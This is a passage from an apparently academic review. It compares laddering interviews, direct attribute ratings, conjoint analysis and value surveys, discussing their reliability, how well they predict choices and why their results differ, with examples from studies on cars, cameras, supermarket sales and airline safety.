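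Sheluga and colleagues' results suggest that methods agree better when both make people weigh one attribute against another. But Jaccard and colleagues found only a slight correlation between paired comparisons and conjoint analysis, so this may not be a general rule.

Martin and Winteregg also don't say whether they calculated the correlations across people or across attributes within each person. If they did it within each person, priorities that nearly everyone shares could have raised the correlations.

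### How much of the gap is unreliability?

Heeler and colleagues reported reliabilities of .81 for direct ratings and .71 for conjoint analysis. Correcting their correlation of .588 for unreliability gives:

.588 ÷ √(.81 × .71) ≈ .78

On this evidence, direct ratings and conjoint analysis measure much the same thing. After the same correction, the correlation with the display board is about .67 for direct ratings and .44 for conjoint analysis. Even allowing for error, what people look at seems to differ from what drives their conjoint answers.

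The corrected figure of .78 depends heavily on the two reliabilities, which may be the wrong kind. The correction requires a measure of how consistent each person is, but Heeler and colleagues used a form of inter-rater reliability. If the raters were the respondents, it measures how far people shared the same priorities. Respondents who all put price first would agree well with one another even if each of them ranked the remaining attributes differently every week.

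Leigh, MacKay and Summers (1984) had people repeat the tasks and found much lower reliabilities. Those for attribute weights were .41 to .54 for several kinds of conjoint analysis and .38 to .51 for several kinds of direct question. Correcting Heeler and colleagues' correlation of .588 with any combination of these would raise it above 1, so these reliabilities can't apply to their study. Sheluga and colleagues' correlation of .38 rises to about .50 when corrected with Heeler's reliabilities and to between .72 and .96 with Leigh's. Direct ratings and conjoint analysis might therefore measure quite different things or nearly the same thing. To find out, a researcher would have to give the same people both tasks twice.

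Leigh and colleagues found much better reliability for the utilities of whole products, at .79 for conjoint analysis and .85 for direct questions. This doesn't mean that the weights were better than they looked. Suppose someone gives flavour a weight of 2 and price a weight of 1 this week, and swaps the two weights next week. The four possible bags have these utilities:

| Bag | This week | Next week |
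|---|---|---|
| Flavoured, $2 | 3 | 3 |
| Flavoured, $3 | 2 | 1 |
| Plain, $2 | 1 | 2 |
| Plain, $3 | 0 | 0 |

The utilities correlate .80 between the weeks, although the person has reversed which attribute matters more, because the cheap flavoured bag is the best and the expensive plain bag the worst with either set of weights. The same effect may also help explain the correlation of .95 in Danes and colleagues' study, because the conjoint results in that comparison were utility estimates. Martin and Winteregg instead suggest that students have more practice at choosing holidays than at buying cars.

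### Testing whether values explain judgments

Instead of comparing weights, a researcher can ask people to judge whole products and then test whether attributes or values account for the judgments. This is one way to run the test that Reynolds proposed in 1985 for the means-end model.

*Interpreting Multidimensional Data with Cognitive Differentiation Analysis* (Perkins and Reynolds, 1995) uses a technique that regresses judgments about pairs of products on ratings of the individual products. In a simple version, a respondent judges how different the products in each pair are, then rates each product separately on several attributes. For every pair, the analyst calculates the gap between the two products' ratings on each attribute. A multiple regression then estimates how much the gaps on each attribute contribute to the judged differences.

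The ratings can cover more than attributes. In the invented example below, a woman rated four brands of chips for strength of taste (1, 1, 4 and 4) and for how much they help her feel good about herself (1, 3, 3 and 5).

| Pair | Judged difference | Gap in taste | Gap in feeling good about herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A and C | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| A and D | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| B and C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
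| B and D | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| C and D | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Gaps in taste alone explain 60% of the variation in the judged differences. Adding the gaps in self-esteem explains all of it, since each judged difference is the sum of the two gaps. An analyst would conclude that self-esteem affects how she sees the brands in a way that taste doesn't capture. To study preferences, the analyst could ask how much more she likes one brand than the other and record which brand has the higher rating.

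Real data would be messier, and six pairs are far too few. Even with plenty of data, the test can show that a value matters beyond the attributes on the list, but not that a ladder is wrong. If the woman's ladder is right, and a strong taste is what makes chips good for her self-esteem, she should also give the strongest-tasting brands the highest ratings for self-esteem. The two sets of gaps would then be nearly identical, and adding those ratings would hardly improve the regression, even though self-esteem could still be the reason for her preference.

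*A Means-End Analysis of Linkages* (1998) also proposes checking laddering results with regressions on survey data about attributes and values. Regressions across people can show a link that the people themselves don't make, as with the older travellers who want both quiet hotels and security without connecting the two. Running a separate regression for each person avoids this problem, because all the gaps and judgments in each regression come from the same person.

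### Working out utilities from reasons

Conjoint analysts use people's choices to estimate utilities, which represent what those people care about. Dellaert, Arentze and colleagues (2014), in *Decomposing the Utility of Complex Alternatives from Mental Representation of Decisions*, tried to estimate the same kind of utilities from people's reasons, without observing any choices.

Dellaert and colleagues asked 594 Dutch adults to imagine that they had just moved to a new city for work and had to plan where to buy groceries, when to go, and whether to take the car, the bus or a bicycle. An online program then asked, in the style of a laddering interview, which attributes they had in mind and which benefits those attributes affected. Respondents picked their answers from lists the researchers had built from six interviews and a pilot study with 139 people. The chains stop at benefits, such as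 saving time or relaxation. The researchers left out values because they consider them stable from one decision to the next.

The model assumes that thinking about a reason takes effort, so people do it only when it is likely to help them tell the options apart. The gain from considering a chain is:

gain = importance of the benefit × effect of the attribute on the benefit × effect of the decision on the attribute

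If the gain is larger than the mental effort, the person is more likely than not to mention the chain. The analyst works backwards from how often people mention each chain and estimates the terms on the right. An attribute's utility is then a sum over all the benefits it affects:

utility of attribute = sum of (importance of benefit × effect of attribute on benefit)

Effects that harm a benefit count as negative. People's chains don't show whether an effect is positive or negative, so the researchers use common sense to decide. For example, they assume that a longer journey makes it harder to save time.

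This solves the problem of dividing an attribute's weight between several benefits, because the calculation starts from the benefits. It also allows for conflicting reasons. An analyst could extend it to values by adding another step to each chain.

Some of the results are hard to believe, though. Dellaert and colleagues converted the utilities into minutes of travel time. They estimated that crowding in the store was worth 40 minutes and the price level only 7, in a city where getting from one place to another takes 10 minutes. People probably dislike crowds, but low prices seem to win supermarkets a lot of customers.

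This is probably because the method adds up links. In the estimates, crowdedness affects seven benefits, including saving time, ease of shopping and relaxation, while the price level affects two. Relaxation rises from 14th to third of the 18 benefits when the researchers allow for links, because it is linked to 12 attributes. Diversity of products has only four links and drops from second to 13th. But someone who says a crowded store is slow, tiring and unpleasant may be describing one annoyance in three ways.

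Counting mentions can also distort the utilities, because the model has to treat a reason few people mention as either unimportant or weakly linked. But low prices might matter a great deal to a shopper who has only one thing to say about them.

Dellaert and colleagues didn't compare their estimates with a conjoint task or with anyone's choices, so we don't know how closely they would have matched.

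### Do people's reasons fit their choices?

An earlier study with a similar model, *Incorporating Mental Representations in Discrete Choice Models of Travel Behaviour* (Arentze, Dellaert and Chorus, 2013), did ask for choices. In it, 180 Dutch students planned a shopping trip in an invented city. An interviewer first asked open questions about their considerations, using a type of laddering that traces chains from decisions through attributes to benefits. The students then said which means of transport, location and time they would choose.

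The model infers importance from mentions. For trips that included groceries, it estimates the importance of saving effort at 7.63 and the mental effort of considering a reason at 7.29. The difference of 0.34 gives a probability of about 58% that a student would mention the strongest link to saving effort. For flexibility, with an importance of 4.89, the probability is only about 8%.

Arentze and colleagues then compared two models of whether students chose the car, the bus or a bicycle. One used only whether the trip was just for clothes or included groceries. The other also used the reasons each student had given. Adding the reasons raised the adjusted rho-square, a measure of fit that is 0 for a model that gives all three options the same chance, from .283 to .414. The typical probability that the model gave to the option a student actually picked rose from 46% to 58%, compared with 33%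 for guessing.

The students' reasons mostly fit their preferences. Those who mentioned carrying capacity tended to favour the car, those who mentioned exercise the bicycle, and those who mentioned cost the bus, which was free for Dutch students.

Of the evidence here, this comes closest to showing that laddering interviews contain information about choices, but it has several weaknesses. Arentze and colleagues fitted and tested the models on the same 180 choices, and the model with reasons used 20 parameters, compared with 4 for the model without them. Their adjustment for this is only approximate. Two of the estimates were infinite because no student who mentioned exercise or the quality of public transport chose the bus. That pattern has no exceptions in this sample but might not hold for other students.

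The order of the tasks could also have brought the students' choices closer to their interview answers. A student who has just told an interviewer that cycling is good exercise may feel a little awkward choosing the car.

The simpler model was also a weak baseline because all the students saw the same journey times and costs, so it couldn't estimate how much weight they put on either. Conjoint analysis would have varied these attributes and had students choose several times. Because neither model used attributes alone, we can't tell whether asking about benefits improved the predictions or whether a list of the attributes each student had in mind would have done just as well.

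### Which method predicts new choices better?

A fairer test is to estimate each person's weights from one set of questions and use them to predict held-out choices, meaning choices not used in the estimation. Neither approach predicted clearly better in the older studies that Martin and Winteregg reviewed. Leigh and colleagues predicted 36% of choices correctly with conjoint analysis and 35% with direct questions. In Neslin (1981), statistically estimated weights correlated somewhat more strongly with preferences (.56 to .67) than direct ratings did (.47 to .52).

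In *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences*, Netzer and Srinivasan (2011) thought direct ratings do badly because people can call every attribute important, so they designed direct questions that force people to compare attributes. In their study of digital cameras, respondents first rated how desirable each level of each attribute was, such as a resolution of 2, 3, 4 or 5 megapixels. They then ranked all 12 attributes by how much they would value going from the worst level to the best. Finally, they divided 100 points between two attributes at a time. Someone who gives 75 points to resolution and 25 to battery life values the improvement in resolution three times as much.

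A program chose which pairs to ask about. It began with the attributes the person had ranked first, middle and last, then looked for the part of the ranking where the remaining weights were most uncertain. For one respondent, the opening questions gave resolution a weight of 21.4, battery life 8.5 and video 0.7, out of a total of 100 for all the attributes. Four attributes ranked between resolution and battery life, and five between battery life and video. The program multiplied each gap in weight by the number of attributes inside it. The result was higher between resolution and battery life, so the next question was about price, the middle attribute in that interval.

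An attribute's weight and the desirability of a level together give a part-worth:

part-worth = weight of the attribute × desirability of the level (0 to 10) ÷ 10

If resolution has a weight of 20 and a person rates 4 megapixels at 7, the part-worth of that level is 14 points. Adding up a camera's part-worths gives its utility, as in conjoint analysis.

Other respondents did adaptive conjoint analysis. They rated the importance of each attribute and then compared 21 pairs of partly described cameras, which the program also chose based on their earlier answers. Before these tasks, everyone had ranked two sets of four fully described cameras. The researchers checked how often each method correctly predicted a person's favourite in a set. A second study did the same for laptops with 14 attributes, using four sets per person.

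| Method | Cameras | Laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive direct questions (ranking, then dividing points) | 61% | 54% |
| Dividing points between fixed pairs, with no ranking | – | 46% |
| Plain direct ratings | 45% | – |
| Adaptive conjoint analysis | 40% | 46% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

No camera in a set was better than another on every attribute, so a method could succeed only if its attribute weights were roughly right. This makes the result more informative than a correlation between the utilities of whole products.

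The plain ratings came from the first stage of the conjoint surveys. The same people then answered 21 questions about trade-offs between cameras, but their answers didn't improve the predictions. By contrast, ranking the attributes helped a lot. With the ranking and one question about dividing points, the direct method predicted 52% of favourites. Five such questions raised this to 61%, as high as with the full set.

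What people compare therefore seems to matter, since making them compare things isn't enough by itself. Judging whether 4 megapixels and a short battery life beat 3 megapixels and a long one may be harder than deciding whether resolution or battery life matters more. The adaptive direct questions also produced much more uneven weights. The spread of a person's weights, relative to their average, was .85, compared with .49 for adaptive conjoint analysis and .40 for plain ratings.

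The laptop result is less certain. The published standard errors give a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 17 points for the 8-point advantage over adaptive conjoint analysis. The advantage shrank to 4 points when the researchers used a hierarchical Bayes model, which improves each person's estimates by using data from the other respondents. The advantage for cameras was still 24 points with the same model.

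These studies also don't show that direct questions beat every kind of conjoint analysis. In the adaptive version, respondents rate how strongly they prefer one partial description to another. In choice-based conjoint analysis, respondents pick between products, which is closer to the task in the held-out sets. Netzer and Srinivasan considered the usual choice tasks too demanding with ten or more attributes, and left a comparison with partial descriptions to later research. The participants in both studies were mostly students, and they ranked cameras and laptops they didn't have to pay for.

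The result is partly encouraging for laddering, because it shows that people can report usable weights when asked directly. But laddering interviewers ask why an attribute matters rather than how much, and people can explain well why resolution matters even if they would happily give it up for longer battery life. An interviewer who wanted to predict choices could finish by asking people to rank the attributes they had mentioned and, for a few pairs, to divide points between the two attributes.

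Netzer and Srinivasan think their method could also measure priorities in other long lists, and they mention preliminary evidence from research topics and voter issues. Someone could try it on the values at the tops of a person's ladders. But the camera questions compare definite improvements, such as going from 2 megapixels to 5. A question about whether self-esteem matters more than family has no such levels, so one person might imagine a slight boost in confidence and another losing all self-respect. The researcher would have to describe how much of each value was at stake so that the points meant the same thing for everyone.

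## Interviews and surveys compared with what people do

The camera and laptop studies tested whether people's answers predicted which product they would rank first from descriptions. People give up nothing when they rank a camera or tell an interviewer about their values, so their rankings and answers could match each other without matching what they later do.

Researchers use the word "behaviour" for several different outcomes. Suppose a woman wants to eat fewer chips. She can tell a researcher that she plans to buy one bag a month (intention) or that she bought one last month (self-reported action). Her husband may think she bought three (action rated by someone else), and the shop's till may have recorded five (recorded choice). These measures can differ because people may not follow their plans, may forget or understate what they bought, and may buy things their husbands don't see. Even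 the till record may not show how much she ate, since two of the bags may have been for the children.

### Which survey values go with which actions

In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) studied how Schwartz's ten values relate to common, recurrent behaviours that express them. Stimulation and tradition were strongly linked to the matching behaviours. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately linked, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally.

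Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms explain some of these differences. If everyone in an office signs a colleague's birthday card, we learn little from the signatures about who values benevolence. Nobody has to go skydiving, so people who do probably want excitement. A weak correlation therefore doesn't show that a value fails to motivate people. But scores for security or benevolence are still less useful for predicting actions, and ladders often end at values of this kind, such as a secure future or responsibility for one's family.

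Values also seem to be more closely linked to behaviour among people who rate those values as more important. In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022) found this pattern for self-reported everyday behaviour in a large and varied sample. It held even for behaviour that circumstances constrain, such as the share of spending that goes on clothes and shoes. A single correlation for the whole sample would hide this difference. If ladders mostly end at values that people rate highly, they may pick out the values most closely linked to action.

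Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018), in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, gave seven measures of values to 271 psychology students in Cardiff. They dropped four, including the RVS, because the scores were unreliable or overlapped too much for the analysis, and they didn't use the LOV. Their results therefore can't show whether Schwartz's survey predicts better than the RVS or the LOV.

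The remaining measures were the 57-item PVQ; the Basic Value Survey, in which people rate 18 values in six groups; and a task in which people make nine choices about how to divide points between themselves and a stranger.

The students reported how often they had done 20 helpful things, such as giving money to charity, and how often they did 12 environmentally friendly things, such as turning off lights they weren't using. They also answered questions about their mental health over the last few weeks, which isn't an action. The table shows how much of the variation in each outcome the measures explained, adjusted for the number of scores each measure provides.

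| Measure | Helping (self-reported action) | Environmental behaviour (self-reported action) | Mental health (self-reported state) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ (19 values) | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Basic Value Survey (6 groups of values) | 6% | 8% | 3% (not significant) |
| Dividing points with a stranger | Under 1% | 2% | Under 1% |

The PVQ did best on every outcome, and the other two measures added very little, but its lead would probably shrink in practice. The adjusted figures estimate how much the best possible weights for the 19 values would explain, whereas a researcher has only the weights estimated from the 236 students in the analysis. A standard formula suggests that, among new students, those weights would explain about 6% of the variation in helping and 16% in environmental behaviour, compared with about 3% and 5% for the Basic Value Survey.

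A researcher interested in environmental behaviour may not need to measure all 19 values. Students' scores for valuing care for nature correlated .48 with how environmentally friendly they said they were. That value alone accounted for 23% of the variation, as much as the whole survey did after adjustment. Bouman and colleagues found an even closer link between environmental values and an opinion about government spending, perhaps because holding an opinion takes less effort than an action such as cycling to work.

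The results for helping were less intuitive. Caring for nature again had the highest correlation (.29), while the two kinds of benevolence correlated at only .17 and .20. This may be because the questions covered things like giving a stranger a lift, whereas benevolence in Schwartz's theory concerns people one knows.

Hanel and colleagues expected the points task to predict helping best, since dividing points fairly is a way of helping. But students who usually divided the points evenly had almost the same average helping score as the rest (2.70 and 2.68 on a five-point scale). About 80% of the students were in the even-handed group, so the task didn't separate people much. Being fair with points also takes less sacrifice than giving away money. Making people choose doesn't guarantee a better prediction of what they do, at least when they give up nothing of real value.

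Other comparisons have favoured different surveys. Hanel and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Lima in which the values in the Basic Value Survey had slightly stronger links with intentions and self-reported actions than Schwartz's did. They also cite a 2013 study by Datler and colleagues of the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's measure, which contrasts material security with freedom and self-expression. Inglehart's measure was less reliable than Schwartz's but predicted outcomes such as church attendance and openness to immigration more consistently. How closely a survey's content matches the outcome may matter more than which survey is best overall.

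The correlation of .48 could also be too high because the same students gave both sets of answers, as in Boyd and colleagues' study, and may have wanted to look green in both. Housemates' ratings would help because housemates have less reason to exaggerate someone else's recycling, although students may also tell their housemates how green they are.

### Do ladders predict anything new?

Tests of laddering have mostly used outcomes even further from action. In Pieters and colleagues' study, students explained why they might want to lose weight and also rated how important, relevant, concerning and significant losing weight was to them. The average of these four ratings measures involvement, meaning how much the subject matters to a person, but a highly involved person may still have no plan to diet.

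Pieters and colleagues used regression to test whether involvement depended on which goals a student mentioned or on how the student linked them. For example, two students might both want to look good, one to feel confident and the other to be liked.

| What the regression included | Variation in involvement explained |
|---|---|
| Five goals | 27% |
| Four links between goals | 38% |
| Both | 43% |

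A model with both goals and links fit significantly better than one with goals alone, but not significantly better than one with links alone. This suggests that ladders contain information that a list of a person's goals leaves out.

The evidence is weak, however, because the researchers used a stepwise procedure to choose which goals and links to include. The students had mentioned 12 goals and made 49 different links between them. With only about 50 students, a few of these will correlate with involvement by chance. A rough calculation suggests that even if none were related to involvement, the best four links would typically explain around 30% of the variation and the best five goals about 20%. The links may have done better partly because there were more of them to choose from, and the significance tests don't correct for this.

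The direction of influence is also unclear. The researchers didn't select students who wanted to lose weight, and someone who doesn't care about losing weight will struggle to fill in four ladders, so involvement could produce the links rather than result from them.

Bagozzi and Dabholkar (1994), in *Consumer Recycling Goals and their Effect on Decisions to Recycle*, studied intentions, which are a step closer to action. They reached 133 consumers by dialling random telephone numbers and used laddering to find 19 goals for recycling, 15 of which mattered. Concrete goals, such as reducing waste and keeping landfills from filling up, led to more abstract ones, such as protecting health and providing for future generations.

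In their model, these goals affect the intention to recycle through attitudes and past behaviour. If that is the only route, goals can help explain why someone has a favourable attitude, but they won't improve a forecast for a person whose attitude and recycling habits we already know. It is also odd to place past behaviour after goals that people report today. Someone may have started recycling because the council handed out bins, and later concluded that they were doing it for future generations.

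McCarty and Shrum (1994), in *The Recycling of Solid Wastes*, related personal values to how often 134 undergraduates recycled, a measure closer to action than intention. But comparing the two studies wouldn't show whether ladders or value measures predict recycling better, because the participants and outcomes differ. Testing that would require ladders, survey answers and a later record of what was recycled, all from the same people.

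*Consumers' adoption of autonomous cars as a personal values-directed behavior* (Crisafulli, Guesalaga and Dimitriu, 2025) combined laddering interviews with a large survey. In the interviews, 54 young professionals in Britain watched a two-minute video of a self-driving car, said whether they would adopt one, and then gave reasons both for and against. This produced 112 ladders for adoption and 76 against. Many reasons on both sides started from the same attribute, that the car drives itself. Some people looked forward to the extra time, others worried about losing control, and the same person could do both.

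The researchers then surveyed 601 people, of whom 274 said they would consider using, buying or renting a self-driving car and 327 said they wouldn't. The willing rated ready-made ladders in favour of self-driving cars, and the unwilling rated ladders against them. Among the willing, 72% endorsed every part of a ladder that led from reliability to fewer accidents, to feeling safe, and then to security, while 22% endorsed one that led from new technology to being cool, to feeling confident, and then to social recognition. Among the unwilling, the most popular ladder (64%) led from the high price to having less money to live on, and then to being less able to focus on things that matter.

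Crisafulli and colleagues conclude that personal values guide the decision to adopt such cars. But the survey didn't predict anyone's intention from their values, because people stated their intention first and then saw only reasons that supported it. People who didn't want the car never rated the ladder about reliability. If 72% of them would also have endorsed it, endorsing it wouldn't distinguish them from the people who wanted the car.

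A ladder's popularity also depends partly on its length, because a person had to agree with every part to endorse it. The reliability ladder has four parts, while the one from the car driving itself to getting work done and eventually to happiness has seven. If 85% of people agreed with each part, independently of the others, 52% would endorse the shorter ladder but only 32% would endorse the longer one.

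The interviews could support a better test, because both willing and unwilling people gave reasons for and against. A researcher could check whether the ladders in favour differed between the two groups. Even then, the test would measure only what people said about a car they couldn't yet buy.

### From hypothetical choices to supermarket sales

The doctoral thesis *Beyond Introspection* (Bilovich, 2018) allows a comparison between what people say they would buy and what shoppers actually buy. It used a year of sales from 611 British supermarkets and an online experiment with 2,666 people. Participants imagined doing their regular shopping and picked milk, eggs or tinned tuna from a page that looked like an online shop. Some pages showed exactly the same range of products that real stores had sold.

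For each of these ranges, Bilovich correlated the products' shares of the hypothetical choices with their shares of real sales. The correlations were .95 and .76 for two ranges of milk, .66 and .82 for eggs, and .55 and .32 for tuna. A group's hypothetical choices can therefore come close to its real ones, but the match varies a lot even among everyday foods. Bilovich suggests that tuna buyers may rely more on special offers, packaging or shelf position, which the experiment couldn't reproduce.

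These correlations concern which product people pick, not whether they would buy one at all. Participants had to pick a product each time and then say whether they would really buy it. Leaving out the choices where they said no hardly changed the results. But earlier research that Bilovich reviews found that people in hypothetical tasks tend to overstate what they would pay. If everyone overstates by a similar amount, the most popular carton could stay the same while the forecast of total sales is much too high.

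Participants also answered direct questions about a different food from the one they had chosen. In one task, they divided 100 points among attributes such as price and brand. In another, they gave their least important attribute 0 and their most important 100, then rated the others in between. Bilovich averaged the answers across people and used the averages to predict which product a shopper had bought.

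The first prediction method adds up the part-worths of each product, as in conjoint analysis. The second keeps only the products that are best on the most important attribute, then compares those on the next most important attribute, and so on until one product is left. The table shows the percentage of supermarket purchases that each method predicted correctly.

| Source of the weights | How the model combines them | Milk | Eggs | Tuna |
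|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical choices | Adds them up | 59 | 42 | 13 |
| Dividing 100 points | Adds them up | 18 | 0 | 3 |
| Dividing 100 points | One attribute at a time | 60 | 44 | 42 |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | Adds them up | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | One attribute at a time | 60 | 1 | 9 |
| Guessing | – | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Direct answers could predict sales very well or worse than guessing, depending on how Bilovich asked the question and combined the answers. For eggs, the model that considers one attribute at a time had a 44% success rate using the points but only 1% using the ratings. The two tasks gave similar weights overall, but this model depends heavily on the top attribute, which was free-range in the points and price in the ratings.

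People may honestly believe that price guides their choices more than it does. Bilovich cites a 1990 study by Dickson and Sawyer, who found that supermarket shoppers spent very little time deciding and couldn't recall the price of the item they had just selected. Price may still have influenced them, since a shopper can notice that something is cheap and forget the number. But the finding suggests caution about basing a forecast on the attribute people name first, as one might do with a ladder.

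A success rate of 60% also doesn't show that the models capture individual shoppers' preferences. Each model represents an average consumer and picks one product from each range, so it does well if it picks the best seller. In the shorter range of tuna, one product had 47% of sales, so a forecaster who always named it would be right almost half the time without knowing anyone's preferences. The sales data came from people other than the participants, so Bilovich couldn't check whether a participant bought what they had picked.

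Bilovich's thesis compares ethical consumers, meaning people who say that concerns such as the environment affect what they buy, with other shoppers. When asked directly which attributes mattered, the ethical consumers disagreed among themselves more than the other shoppers did. But the preferences Bilovich inferred from hypothetical choices of milk and eggs were similar in both groups. General ethical concerns seem to have had little effect on these routine choices, even though environmental values predicted self-reported behaviour fairly well among the Cardiff students. Either the self-reports were too flattering, or people act on their values in other ways, such as by taking the bus.

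Answers to direct questions don't always differ from choices like this. In another of the thesis's studies, on attitudes to the United States in urban Pakistan, direct and indirect measures gave similar results, and pro-American advertisements did little to change either. People may know their political views better than their reasons for choosing a carton of milk. But neither measure recorded what people did outside the study.

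Researchers can also compare values with public records instead of sales. In *A New Archival Approach to the Study of Values and Value–Behavior Relations*, Bardi, Calogero and Mullen counted value words in American newspapers from 1900 to 2000 and reported that the counts could predict objective indicators of behaviour that expresses those values. This method avoids self-reports, but it measures a whole society, not individuals. If newspapers print more words about tradition in decades when more couples marry, we still don't know whether the people who marry are the ones who value tradition.

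None of the laddering studies discussed so far compared people's ladders with their purchase records or with anyone else's account of what they did. The Dutch study of shopping trips came closest. Students' reasons helped explain which means of transport they chose, but those choices were hypothetical too.

A study with loyalty-card data could fill this gap, although forecasts based on past purchases would be hard to improve on. If a woman has bought the same strong-flavoured chips every week for a year, her records predict next week's purchase almost perfectly, and her ladder can add little even if it is right. Ladders should be more useful when the shop changes what it sells. Suppose it introduces a mild chip in a very small bag. Her records contain nothing like it, but her ladder suggests that she might try it, because she likes strong chips as a way of eating less. Another customer with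 identical records, who buys strong chips only for their taste, would probably ignore the new ones.

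## Why the methods give different answers

Random error and mismatched lists of values may explain much of the disagreement between interviews, surveys and choices, but probably not all of it. Even a woman who responded to each method the same way every time could appear to value different things in an interview, a survey and a shop, because "important" doesn't mean the same thing in all three. The questions might also change what she values, or she might not know what drives her choices.

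### What comes to mind, what matters and what decides

Boat manufacturers often ask customers how important each factor was in their decision to buy, according to Boating Industry's *The Meaning of "Importance"*. A buyer might give the highest importance rating to a hull that doesn't leak because she would never buy a boat without one, even though none of the boats she looked at leaked. The marketing researchers James Myers and Mark Alpert pointed out in 1968 that people can desire an attribute without it affecting what they buy.

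Van Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues (2007) built on that idea in *The validity of attribute-importance measurement*, a review of the ten most common ways of measuring attribute importance. Asking people to list attributes should mainly capture salience, which is how easily an attribute comes to mind. Direct ratings should capture relevance, which is how much the attribute matters to the person in general, and conjoint analysis should capture determinance, which is how much it changes a particular choice.

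If this explains the disagreement, methods that measure the same dimension should agree more than methods that measure different dimensions, however carefully researchers use them. Van Ittersum and colleagues found this pattern when they re-examined earlier studies. But the result depends on how they grouped the methods, and researchers who already know which methods correlated can put those methods in the same group. A new study that fixed the groups in advance would be a stronger test.

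Some of the older results are also hard to classify. The measure based on conditional probabilities agreed closely with conjoint analysis in the spring break study but with direct ratings in the study of cars and birth control.

Airline safety shows how far relevance and determinance can come apart. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, calls safety arguably the most important quality of commercial aviation, yet airlines rarely compete on it. Statistical analyses usually can't distinguish the safety records of similar airlines in the same region. In Savage's model, if two airlines are otherwise alike, a passenger compares them like this:

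advantage of the safer airline = cost to the passenger of being in a crash × difference in crash risk − difference in fare

Suppose a passenger would count being in a crash as a loss of $10 million. If one airline's crash risk is higher than another's by 1 in 100,000 flights, a flight on the safer airline is worth an extra $100 to her. If the difference is 1 in 10 million, it is worth an extra $1. If there is no difference, safety doesn't affect her choice, however much she worries about crashes.

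Passengers also have to know about a difference in safety before they can act on it. Savage argues that airlines see little point in offering exceptional safety because passengers wouldn't notice it and so wouldn't pay for it. Ticket sales could therefore understate people's concern for safety even where one airline is safer.

The values that a laddering interview uncovers can depend on which products are compared. The interviewer often begins by asking how the products differ, so a passenger comparing three similar airlines has no reason to bring up safety. She might start with legroom and end at self-esteem, then rate security highest in a value survey, without contradicting herself. If the interviewer had asked her to compare a familiar airline with one that had just had two crashes, her ladder might well have ended at security.

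When options do differ in safety, safety can dominate the choice. *Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy* (2026) compares doctors' direct ratings of seven attributes with the importance inferred from their choices between hypothetical prescriptions. The table shows four of the seven attributes.

| Attribute | Share of importance, direct ratings | Share of importance, choices |
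|---|---|---|
| Drug efficacy | 15.8% | 5.6% |
| Safety of the fetus | 15.6% | 71.1% |
| Doctor's experience with the medicine | 14.4% | 1.0% |
| Patient's willingness | 13.8% | 8.5% |

The doctors' direct ratings barely distinguish between the seven attributes, whose shares are close to the 14.3% each would have had if rated equally. The order of the attributes in the ratings and their order in the choices correlate at only .25. A doctor may reasonably consider efficacy essential and still choose mainly on safety, particularly if the medicines on offer differ more in safety than in efficacy. The shares from the choices depend on the levels of each attribute in the hypothetical prescriptions, just as the importance of price in the chips example depended on the price range.

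### General values and particular situations

In the airline example, the passenger's concern for safety stays the same and only its effect on her choice varies. The importance of a value could also change from one situation to another, so a general survey and a laddering interview about one product could give different results even if both measured importance perfectly.

Heath (2004), in *Investigation of Dynamic Value Hierarchy in Environmental Issues*, tested this with residents of Victoria, Canada. In the first of two studies, 211 people filled in a shortened SVS with an extra item about pursuing economic development. They then read eight versions of a story about a plan to open a provincial park to mining, in which they could write to a politician about the plan. For each version, they rated from 1 to 10 how important economic development and protecting the environment were in guiding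 this decision.

The versions differed in whether the reader would gain from the mine or from the park, which side other people favoured, and whether the environmental damage or the economic gain would come first. The second study, with 284 residents and a different environmental issue, varied the timing of the damage and the gain separately.

People's ratings changed with the situation. The timing of the environmental damage had the largest effect, followed by self-interest, which Heath had expected to matter most. Other people's opinions mattered only when the decision was public, in the second study. If an interview is more public than an anonymous questionnaire, the two could give different answers even about the same situation.

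People who rated a value highly in the SVS still tended to rate it highly in the stories, and the situation changed their ratings less. The situation had the most influence on people who cared little about either value. A survey should therefore agree most closely with judgments about particular situations when people hold the value strongly. This is consistent with the finding by Lee, Bardi and colleagues that values and behaviour are more closely linked among such people.

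But part of Heath's result could come from the rating scale. Someone who rates protecting the environment at 10 when the damage is gradual can't rate it higher when the damage is immediate, while someone who starts at 6 can. Reading all the versions together may also have exaggerated the effect of the situation by making the differences between them stand out, since people usually face just one version in real life.

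Some values may not vary in this way. Heath describes research by the psychologist Jonathan Baron on protected values, which people refuse to trade for anything. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to cut down an old forest will give the same answer whether the mine brings ten jobs or a thousand. A conjoint analysis would still give the forest a finite part-worth, since the usual model assumes that enough of one thing can always make up for the loss of another.

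### Whether asking "why" creates the answer

Of the three methods, only laddering requires people to give reasons, and those reasons may have had nothing to do with their choice. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that when people explain what they did, they often judge what would be a plausible cause rather than observe their own thinking.

In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had any effect.

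Another study gives stronger evidence that people rely on plausible theories. Students read an upsetting passage from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description didn't detectably change the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said it increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect, so those who had read it seemed to know no more about its influence than people who were guessing.

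If ladders work like this, other people should be able to guess them. A researcher could ask strangers why someone might like strong-flavoured chips and compare their guesses with the buyers' ladders. If the guesses matched a buyer's ladder no better than they matched everyone else's, the guesses would reflect only common ideas about chips. But if buyers who said they wanted to eat less did eat less when given strong chips, and other buyers didn't, the ladders would contain information about individuals.

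Nisbett and Wilson expect people's explanations to be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. A low price usually meets both conditions, but an item's position on a table doesn't. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be mistaken, so their studies don't measure how often everyday explanations are wrong.

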